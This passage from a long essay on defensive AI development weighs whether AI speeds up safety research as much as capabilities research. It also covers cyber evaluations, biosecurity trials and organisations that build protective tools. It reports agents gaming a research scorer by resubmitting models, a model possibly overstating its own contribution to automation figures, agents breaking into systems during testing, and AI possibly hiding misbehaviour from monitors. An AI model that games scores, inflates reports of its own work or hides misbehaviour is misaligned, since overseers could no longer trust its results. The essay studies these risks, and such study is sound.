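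If the gap AISI measured also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. It may take longer. AISI warned that its result can't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large improvement that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as "significantly below" the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

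Defenders can't do much to lengthen this period, but they can use more of it by preparing their staff and systems in advance, so that they can start installing patches on the first day. In the longer term, developers can also search new code for flaws before they release it. This may be the more lasting benefit, because users don't have to patch flaws that were fixed before release.

### What have attackers gained?

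Official tests show that AI has become much better at attacking. AISI has evaluated these abilities since 2023 and saw some of the largest improvements yet in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. These networks have no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into.

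The public record doesn't yet show a matching rise in successful attacks, leaving aside the break-ins that AI companies' own agents carried out during testing (discussed later). In the first half of 2026, researchers identified 495 flaws that attackers had begun to use, or 1.4% of all flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. Of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI tools, attackers had used 14. VulnCheck also found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day they became public fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

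The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit rises. This would happen if published flaws increased by half and exploited ones by a tenth. AI has certainly increased the number of published flaws, which in June was 43% above the average for the previous six months, according to Recorded Future. The security company Rapid7 reports that newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40% in the second quarter. Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks, and "up to" could mean a much smaller rise, but its figure and VulnCheck's could both be right.

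The fall in early attacks is better evidence that defenders are keeping up with attackers, because it doesn't depend on how many obscure flaws researchers publish. But most of the data comes from months when only selected users had the strongest models, so it suggests that defenders did well during that head start. We can't tell from it what will happen once anyone can download a model like Mythos Preview while thousands of the flaws it found are still unfixed.

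### Biology as a contrasting case

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. Defence is therefore slower in biology, even when AI does the research quickly. Attackers face physical obstacles too, because AI advice doesn't give a beginner laboratory skills or a working laboratory.

In a randomised trial published in February, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Some of the 153 participants could use AI and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, so the trial found no sign that AI made novices more likely to succeed.

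With groups of about equal size, those percentages represent roughly four and five people. A rough calculation from such small numbers can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate, or that it made success much rarer. The novices also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. The result may not apply to trained biologists, who can already do the practical work and might gain more from advice. The trial is therefore reassuring only about novices using mid-2025 models. It also counts slightly against hopes for fast AI-assisted biodefence, since protective research depends on laboratory work too.

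AI's effect on screening DNA orders has been easier to measure. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in the journal Science, found that the screening software companies used couldn't reliably recognise dangerous proteins once AI had redesigned them. The software's developers then updated it, and the new versions caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to work. Much as in Project Glasswing, researchers used AI to find a weakness and helped to fix it before anyone was known to have exploited it. An update to screening software also spreads almost as easily as any other patch. But it protects people only if the companies that make DNA use it, and missing 3% of threats matters more when the threat is a pandemic virus than when it is a browser flaw.

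### Must defence succeed everywhere?

Some researchers think success in one field is only weak evidence that the overall strategy can work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some weapons, such as biological ones, appear much easier to develop than to defend against. They argue that defence would have to succeed in every relevant domain, since attackers need only one in which it fails. If there were five such domains and defenders had an independent 90% chance of success in each, they would have only about a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

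This is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, and the evidence from 2026 supports part of it. Even in cybersecurity, where defenders had the best AI first and can copy a repair with almost no effort, most of the known flaws in open-source software remained unfixed. There is no reason to expect defence to be easier in biology.

The requirement applies only to "relevant" domains, those in which a single failure could be irreversible. Most failures in cybersecurity are damaging but survivable, and people can learn from them, so defenders don't need to win there every time. If there were two such domains instead of five, the chance in the example would be 81%. Partial defences also help within a domain. Screening that stops most orders won't stop every attacker, but it reduces the number who can try and gives the authorities more chances to catch them.

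Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, would rather build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide and then use them. Their plan would also fail if one capable developer refused to stop and nobody could force it to. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. A halt could prevent the development of more dangerous models, which patching cannot do. But it would leave existing open-weight models in circulation, so people would still need defences against them.

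## Can AI speed up safety research as much as capabilities research?

Software patches and DNA screening protect people from those who misuse technology, but they do much less against an AI system that its own developers can't control. The main protection against such a system is safety research, which has to produce working methods before capabilities research produces a system that needs them. AI now speeds up both kinds of research, so the outcome depends on how much it speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research.

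Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, a dangerous system is 10 years away and the methods for making it safe are 7 years away, so the methods would be ready 3 years before the system. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capabilities research four times as fast, the methods will be ready in 3.5 years, but the system will arrive in 2.5 years, a year before them. In this example, the methods are ready first only if the speed-up in safety research is more than 0.7 times the speed-up in capabilities research.

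If AI makes both safety and capabilities research four times faster, the safety methods still come first, but their lead shrinks from 3 years to 9 months. Developers and governments would have to adopt the methods in that time, and AI may not help them do so any faster.

### A formula for the speed-up

When AI does part of a job faster, the rest of the job takes up a growing share of the time. Computer engineers call the resulting limit Amdahl's law. If AI automates a share $p$ of the work and does that share $s$ times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

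$$k = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose AI does the work it automates ten times faster than people do in both fields, but automates 80% of capabilities research and only 50% of safety research. Capabilities research then runs 3.6 times faster, and safety research 1.8 times faster, or about half as much. In the example, the dangerous system therefore arrives about a year before the methods for making it safe.

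The share of safety research that AI automates matters more than how fast the AI works. If people still do half of the work, the pace of research can at most double. AI that does the other half ten times faster than people would speed up research 1.8 times, and making it a hundred times faster would raise that only to just under 2. Automating 60% of the work with the ten-times-faster AI would raise it to 2.2. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the same reasoning to AI progress as a whole, arguing that even a hundredfold speed-up of some parts would achieve little if the other parts stayed slow.

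Anthropic shows signs of this limit. People there can't review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents Anthropic employees direct spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Time that people spend checking AI work therefore belongs in the slow part of the formula, and safety research may need a lot of checking.

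### Moving people or computing power

Safety research can keep up with capabilities research even at a lower rate of automation, because people can move resources into it. Suppose 80 of every 100 researchers work on capabilities and 20 on safety, and output rises in proportion to staff. Suppose also that safety gets 6% of the computing power, and the automated part of each field runs at a speed proportional to its computing power.

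| Case | Capabilities speed-up | Safety speed-up | Dangerous system arrives | Safety methods ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 years | 7 years |
| AI automates 80% of capabilities work and 50% of safety work | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, and 13 researchers move to safety | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| The same, and safety's computing power doubles instead | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |

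Moving 13 people restores the original balance, and the methods are ready a year before the system. Most of the benefit comes from the larger safety team. If funders trained 13 new safety researchers and nobody left capabilities research, the methods would still be ready after 2.3 years, half a year before the system. In practice, researchers aren't interchangeable and newcomers take time to become useful.

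Doubling the computing power for safety research hardly helps in this example, because people are the bottleneck. It would help much more if 95% of the research were automated, raising the speed-up from about 7 times to about 10 times. The best use of resources therefore changes as automation advances, and whoever allocates them inside a lab (discussed later) needs to know which parts of safety research AI can do.

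### Safety research with a measurable goal

The strongest evidence that AI can do some of this work is the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, in which agents found a way to make a model less deceptive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports tests of agents on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, and jailbreaks, where a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful.

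Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. The agents shared their results and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret from them to check whether the improvement was real.

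The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they almost always reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average, but Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result. People with the same chance to experiment might have done much better. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so it was partly luck.

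An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour, so agents can try many ideas that nobody would pay a person to test. The authors see a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Building the tests is a substantial part of the work. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't carry over to others, so people need to write several good tests for each failure.

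A monitor and a follow-up review found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, but according to the study, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The experiment probably also overstates how fast harder safety research could go. Five agents can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for three days, 150 trials would take the same five agents three months. Chen and colleagues also raise this concern. They expect alignment to keep improving but think it may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

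### Is there a safety feedback loop?

A more capable model is usually better at improving the capabilities of its successor. Some sceptics doubt that safety research has a similar feedback loop, because a safer model isn't necessarily better at making its successor safe. The successor may also be harder to make safe because it is more capable.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score on a behavioural audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

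This is good evidence that a weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one. But it covers only one step of the loop, and the early version had already had some training on alignment-related data. For the loop to last, the improved model would have to do the same for its successor, and find failures that nobody has written a test for. According to the paper, agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or very rare. The paper suggests training models to predict such failures from those of earlier generations, but this is still a proposal.

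### Research without a measurable goal

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

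The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. Of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

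Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's software for running agents, and saw most of the same problems. Two questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. The graders' objections were severe enough that bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections, but a stronger model might do better.

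The agents in the study failed at both of their research questions, only one of which was close to alignment, so the study doesn't show that safety research is harder to automate than capabilities research. That question, from researchers at AISI, was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was an ordinary machine learning question about detecting when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle reliably.

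Whether AI can speed up safety research as much as capabilities research depends on how much of each field consists of open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended, because companies may make most of their progress by improving well-defined scores. If so, current agents could speed up capabilities research a great deal while barely speeding up the hardest part of safety research.

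### How much faster is capabilities research now?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely on its own.

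IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built this index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude could therefore inflate the result by overestimating its own contribution. Epoch AI, the research group whose automation scale Anthropic used, asked in October whether AI can automate AI research yet and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

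The share of tasks Claude does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% ten times faster and nothing else changed, research would run only 1.3 times faster. If it also made the shared work 1.4 times faster, research would run about 1.7 times faster.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since estimated the speed-up from the results, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff between August and October. It concluded that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which would mean that AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, some employees put their own speed-up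 as high as 12 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already warned that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

METR's estimate is better evidence than the polls, but other researchers can't fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

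None of these figures measures the speed-up for safety research separately. The closest evidence is how Anthropic divided its computing power in one week of July. Safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for research that AI carried out. Safety teams may rely on AI more than other teams do, or the difference may only reflect capabilities teams' large training runs, which would lower safety's share of the total. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's warning that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

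If AI made capabilities research 1.7 times faster but safety research less than about 1.2 times faster, the ratio would already be below the 0.7 needed in the example. Nobody has published measurements showing whether this has happened.

### Work that experiments can't check

The agents in Anthropic's study did the experimental kind of alignment research, which Carlsmith expects to be much easier to automate than conceptual work.

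When capabilities research runs 3.6 times faster, as in the example, safety research has to run at least 2.5 times faster to finish first. According to the formula, AI that works ten times faster than people would have to do at least two-thirds of the safety research to reach that speed. If more than a third of safety research is conceptual and AI can't help with that part, the safety methods will arrive too late unless more people work on them.

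Carlsmith adds that people can evaluate either a piece of research or the process that produced it. Someone who can't check a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Safety researchers usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to get the right answer, but less evidence that an AI is, since it may have learned to produce whatever earns approval. So they need to check an AI's work more carefully than a colleague's, even if the AI isn't working against them.

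Alignment is also a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. These experts disagree about which existing research is good, so a company that wants to train an AI to do conceptual research would first have to decide whose judgement to use.

Carlsmith plans to use automated experiments to find better ways of judging conceptual work, which would let AI do more of safety research over time. This helps only if the better methods arrive before capabilities research has moved too far ahead, and the experiments may be slow.

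### Would poor work pass?

Even if AI produces a lot of safety research, its quality may be hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues worry about unnoticed errors, and work that looks competent but isn't very good poses the same problem. Suppose agents write 100 papers, of which 10 are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound papers and 20% of the poor ones, they will accept 9 sound papers and 18 poor ones, so two-thirds of the accepted papers will be poor. Reviewers need to be more accurate as agents produce more poor work.

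Kirgis and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since the human graders easily recognised both papers as bad. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and such a detailed review takes days. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

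AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. In the agents' own review process, they never judged a draft good enough, which suggests that they can recognise poor work. But both papers were poor, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one. One outside review tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A company in a hurry could likewise rely too much on the most lenient reviewer.

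Poor work also gets through in capabilities research, but researchers can usually tell that a training method has failed because the model is disappointing. They may not discover that a safety method has failed until a more capable system behaves badly. This is the best reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and it would still apply if AI became equally skilled at both.

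### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason why safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research. Safety is harder to measure, particularly if an AI hides its misbehaviour, because an apparent improvement may only mean that the AI has become better at hiding it. The paper proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. Some would show directly whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research.

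| Question | Easier measures | More demanding measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up safety research as much as capabilities research? | Tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys | Randomised trials comparing people and AI |
| Can people still oversee the research? | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI has permission to do | Records of AI subverting its instructions; later reviews of how well oversight worked |
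| How much of the research has AI taken over? | Number of researchers; division of computing power; share of spending that goes to capital instead of staff | How researchers spend their time |

They recommend using several measures together, because each is unreliable alone. For example, AI use in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in AI-written work. Oversight at Anthropic already depends heavily on automation. One monitoring system there flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to people. People therefore see very little of the agents' work, and these figures don't show how many serious problems the system misses.

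*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also finds that existing evidence is insufficient and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry-wide totals. This would partly answer McCandlish's concern about giving competitors a roadmap, since companies can report a speed-up without explaining how they achieved it.

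A randomised trial would be the most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research. A company could take comparable projects from its safety and capabilities teams, randomly choose which ones may use AI, and record how long each takes. Experts would also need to grade the finished work without knowing whether AI was used. Otherwise, a safety team that produced weak results in half the time would appear to have doubled its speed. The trial should include conceptual projects, although they are harder to grade than experiments, because leaving them out would make safety research look easier to speed up than it is.

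## Why found an organisation to build protective tools?

Some people have founded separate organisations to turn models trained by other companies into protective tools, mainly because companies tend to build too little protection. Frontier labs decide for themselves how much effort to put into safety, and a lab with commercial rivals has little reason to build, for example, a tool that helps two governments check a treaty.

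### Who pays for protection?

A *public good* benefits people whether or not they pay for it. If one city detects a new virus in its sewage early enough to stop an outbreak, people in every other city benefit too, but nobody can charge them for it. Suppose a detection system costs $20 million and saves a country $100 million in expected losses, but its maker can collect only $5 million from customers. The maker would lose $15 million, so no company would build the system, even though it would leave the country $80 million better off.

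Let $B$ be the total benefit of a protective tool, $C$ the cost of building it and $s$ the share of the benefit that a company selling it can collect. The company builds the tool only if $sB > C$, but society gains whenever $B > C$. If society would gain but the company would lose money, a donor or government has to cover the shortfall, $C - sB$, for the tool to be built.

Fist, Burga and Hwang apply this argument to AI in *Preparing for Launch*, an essay introducing a collection of project proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They expect markets to neglect AI that checks published experiments by repeating them, and research on treatments that nobody can patent. They add that companies may avoid research that is risky and expensive to start, even when they could charge for the result. They estimate that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives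 roughly $100 million a year and makes up about 2% of published AI papers.

Markets supply some kinds of safety well. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. He calls this a safety loop, and it works best when customers bear an obvious, immediate risk. It works badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, is hard to measure or is spread thinly over many people.

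His account fits what investors now fund. Trent AI, a London company that sells security for AI agents, raised $13 million in its first funding round, according to The Next Web's *Trent AI raises $13M to build multi-agent security* (2026). A company that deploys agents bears much of the loss if somebody hijacks them, so it will pay for protection, and donors have little reason to fund such tools as well.

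Investors can also push an organisation towards whatever sells. A start-up that wants to detect pandemics may find that drug companies will pay for the same sensors to speed up their trials. If it focuses on those customers, it may become a good business that does little to stop pandemics. People call this *mission drift*, which is when an organisation moves away from its founding purpose under commercial or political pressure.

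The public-good argument has exceptions. One proposal in the Institute for Progress collection, Miles Brundage's "Operation Patchlight", would use advanced AI to give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started doing much of this through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Both companies had built models that could break into software, so they had an obvious reason to act to protect their reputations. But their programmes mostly find and repair flaws. They do much less to help a hospital that takes more than a year to install a patch, and a separate organisation might take on that kind of work.

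### Whom would both sides trust?

Some tools work only if rivals trust the provider. An AI negotiator, for instance, has to read both sides' secrets. A Chinese ministry is unlikely to hand its negotiating position to an American company that also sells to the Pentagon. Both sides are more likely to trust a non-profit that has no stake in the deal and lets them inspect its work.

But the non-profit's tool would still run on somebody else's model, which users may distrust. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that even if the model were perfectly fair, half of the intended users would think it was biased to the left and the other half to the right. The reader suggested training a separate language model for these projects and publishing all of its training data. The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that supports work on such tools, agreed in reply that distrust may hold back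 some applications. It proposed testing how honestly and fairly models reason, and correcting problems as people find them.

Training a new model would cost far more than building a tool, and the model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones. A cheaper option is to give the same case to models from several developers and show both sides where the answers differ. This would expose a bias peculiar to one model, but not one that they all share. The organisation could also run an open-weight model on computers that both sides control, so that no lab sees their secrets. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but this matters less in a negotiation than in a race to patch software.

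Dependence on the labs also limits what an organisation can build. A small team outside Project Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview and had to work with weaker models. An organisation founded to be independent may therefore still need a lab to give it access to the models its work requires.

### Starting before there are customers

If governments look for a supplier only after a new danger appears, the supplier will probably be late. Fist and colleagues hope that tests of new models, and the labs' own early use of them, will give society an "adaptation buffer", a period of warning before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. If early versions of a model showed new skill at designing pathogens, for example, a government could stockpile protective equipment and expand sewage monitoring. Somebody has to build the warning system and plan the response before emergency funding is available.

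However, a team that starts early may spend its money on something the next model makes cheap. Fist and colleagues give the example of *formal verification*, mathematically proving that a program does what its designers specified. When they wrote, verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would have been enormously expensive, but they thought better AI might suddenly make it affordable. They would therefore wait to do the verification, but start on the slow process by which governments buy software and measure how fast the AI is improving, so that people know when to act.

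This is good advice for a small organisation. A frontier lab can copy a clever feature in its next release more easily than it can match an agreement with 50 health agencies to test a tool as soon as it works. Donors may need persuading, though, because an agreement gives them less to look at than a working product.

### Building without permission

Sandberg's point that a defence needs only one willing funder is also a reason to found an organisation. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) describes the choice as whether to "blunt the spear" with bans and regulation or "strengthen the shield" with better defensive technology, which he considers "close to a free lunch" whatever one thinks of regulation.

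The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research and development lab, chose differential technological development as its strategy partly because the approach can make progress without directly opposing existing incentives. The institute also thinks people can apply it at any stage of a technology's development, without predicting the effects perfectly.

Clifford's phrase is too generous. One of his examples is missile defence, which he thinks would quickly avert the disaster in a recent book about nuclear war. But such a system might make its owner more willing to strike first, as Nielsen's discussion of Reagan's missile shield showed. If builders don't need permission, nobody can stop them from making a mistake. This matters more for a tool that shifts power between states than for one that screens DNA orders.

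Users also have to consent, and existing institutions usually already have the users. A start-up can write an outbreak detector on its own, but it needs a national health service's consent to install the detector there.

One way around this is for the users to found the organisation. The city of San Jose started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to help local governments use AI, and is now turning it into an independent non-profit (Macasero, *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*). The coalition works on policies and good practice and doesn't build tools. But a toolmaker with several cities on its board would at least know what they need before it started building.

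### Changing what the market rewards

Even a successful organisation may leave the underlying cause of the problem in place. In 2019 Nielsen asked people on Twitter what they were doing about climate change, and about 150 replied. Several said that cutting their own emissions wouldn't address the cause, so they preferred to vote for a change in the system. Nielsen doesn't fully agree, but he thinks people working on protective technology should also look for underlying causes. He thinks the main one is that markets and institutions reward protection too weakly.

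Nielsen therefore wants to change what they reward. One option is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. If training a certain kind of model were expected to do $50 million of harm to the public, a tax of that size would make the developer take the harm into account and give it a reason to pay for any safeguard that cost less than it saved in tax. He also suggests a venture capital fund for protective technology, which could receive the tax proceeds.

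Another mechanism on his list is the *dominant assurance contract*. Suppose 100 banks would each gain $50,000 from a shared security tool that costs $4 million, but each would prefer the others to pay. An organiser could ask each bank for $40,000, promise to build the tool only if all 100 sign, and otherwise return the money with a bonus of $1,000. A bank that signs gains $10,000 if the others sign too and $1,000 if they don't, so signing is better either way. The organiser risks paying up to $99,000 in bonuses. The method works only when the organiser knows roughly what the tool is worth to each buyer, which is much harder to establish for pandemic protection than for a shared security tool.

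Measurement is also the main weakness of a safety tax, because nobody knows the expected harm from a new model well enough to set the rate. Nielsen accepts that some harms are hard to measure or to attribute to anyone. He notes that society has mostly responded to problems such as acid rain and the ozone hole through other arrangements, often a mixture of government action and open collaboration.

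Nielsen is right that founding organisations one at a time won't correct a market that undersupplies protection. But a tool could stop being useful before tax law changes. Organisations can also help change the law, for instance by collecting the records of AI incidents that a regulator would need to set a tax. Until it changes, each organisation still needs somebody to cover its shortfall.

### What have such organisations achieved?

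The record is short and comes mostly from what the organisations have published about themselves. It covers a fellowship, a programme for start-ups, a non-profit lab and a set of proposals for the American government.

From July to October 2025, the Future of Life Foundation ran a fellowship that offered each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. It also offered a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts (Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*). The foundation described the programme as something between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. Fellows were to produce plans and prototypes, then present them to possible funders, including the foundation, which also offered to help some fellows found new organisations.

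The foundation later told the reader of Forethought's newsletter that people were taking several of the projects further, in several cases with its support. It was considering more fellowships but hadn't decided. Having several projects continue is a reasonable result for such a short programme. Ten fellows would cost at most $500,000 in stipends, and funders can look at a prototype before they commit to a whole organisation. But the foundation didn't say in its reply how many people use the tools, and a project can survive on a grant without any users. Twelve weeks is enough time to build a prototype, but probably not to persuade a public agency to rely on it.

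Clifford's def/acc programme used private investment. It began in London in September 2024 at Entrepreneurs First, an investment company he co-founded that helps people find a co-founder and start a business. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks. If Entrepreneurs First then chose to invest, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company, valuing it at about $1.6 million. It also invested another $125,000 that would turn into shares at a later funding round, and worked with the founders for a further 12 weeks.

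Microsoft became the programme's exclusive cloud partner and offered its start-ups up to $350,000 in computing credits, along with access to models from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. A start-up could therefore receive more in computing credits from Microsoft than in cash from its main investor. The offer was generous, but it also shows how much the start-ups depended on suppliers that were developing AI themselves.

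Muthu writes in *Hacking away at p(doom)*, an account of a later AI safety event at Entrepreneurs First, that the cohort created companies building defensive technologies. It is unclear which companies these were. Entrepreneurs First says that Sefira AI, founded there in 2024, built security filters for generative AI. Its later list for investors includes HelmGuard AI, which sells cybersecurity, and Parakeet Security, which protects AI systems that talk to customers. The list also includes companies that make video advertisements, answer sales calls and manage holiday rentals. Entrepreneurs First doesn't say in these descriptions whether any of the three security companies came from the def/acc programme.

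Of the two security companies on the investor list, HelmGuard reported pilots at financial firms, and Parakeet reported six pilots and nine more companies helping to design its product. Investors can use these figures to judge whether a company can sell, which is the purpose of the list, but they aren't evidence that the products prevented attacks. Both companies protect the customers who pay them, as Nielsen's argument would lead us to expect. This suggests that private investment will produce more tools that protect paying customers than tools that protect the public.

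Clifford now describes def/acc as a programme he ran in 2024. He remains the non-executive chair of Entrepreneurs First, whose parent company raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 billion, but his main job is leading international affairs at Anthropic. The programme had relied heavily on him, since he had promised to run it himself and advise every team it funded. Microsoft had invited people to register their interest in future cohorts. The investment company has outlasted its founder's personal involvement in the programme, so a funder who wants work on a theme to continue should make sure it doesn't depend on one person.

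The AI Objectives Institute has the purest non-profit model of the group. The late Peter Eckersley, an internet security pioneer, founded it. The institute applies existing models and plans no research into making them more capable. Its best-known tool, Talk to the City, takes detailed answers to a questionnaire, groups them into distinct viewpoints and creates a chatbot for each one. Policymakers can question the chatbots much as they would question members of a citizens' assembly.

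The institute lists uses that include making decisions within a trade union, finding out what people in refugee camps need, and working with Metaculus on AI predictions. The work in refugee camps is a good example of a public benefit that a company would struggle to charge for. But a chatbot that misrepresents refugees could harm people who have little chance to correct it. The institute acknowledges that language models aren't yet reliable enough for some uses and says it will begin with small experiments. It doesn't report how many people use the tool or what they decided differently because of it.

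Its other main project, the Open Agency Architecture, was much more ambitious. It would divide a large problem among many limited and verified components, some human and some AI, with people overseeing the points where they connect. The institute planned a prototype that would match or beat ordinary models in restricted environments. This is closer to competing with frontier labs than to building on their models, and it is a hard goal for an organisation that depends on those models. The institute was still publishing in February 2026, according to the newsletter directory Reletter, which lists an issue from that month.

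The Institute for Progress has produced plans for others to carry out. It chose projects that companies are unlikely to undertake on their own and that could be complete or fully set up by 2030. One would collect the data needed to detect new pathogens with AI. Another, "The Great Refactor", would use AI to rewrite important open-source code to remove a common class of security flaws. That proposal looks more useful after Project Glasswing, because rewriting the code once could prevent many flaws that volunteers would otherwise patch one by one. But nobody can use the results of a proposal until somebody funds it, and the main intended customer is the American government.

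This evidence shows that small sums can produce prototypes and companies within months, but not that a new organisation has lowered a large-scale risk. The bigger doubt is whether the tools reach the people who need them, and an organisation's legal form affects that.

### Choosing a legal form

| Form | What it can do | What it can't easily do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
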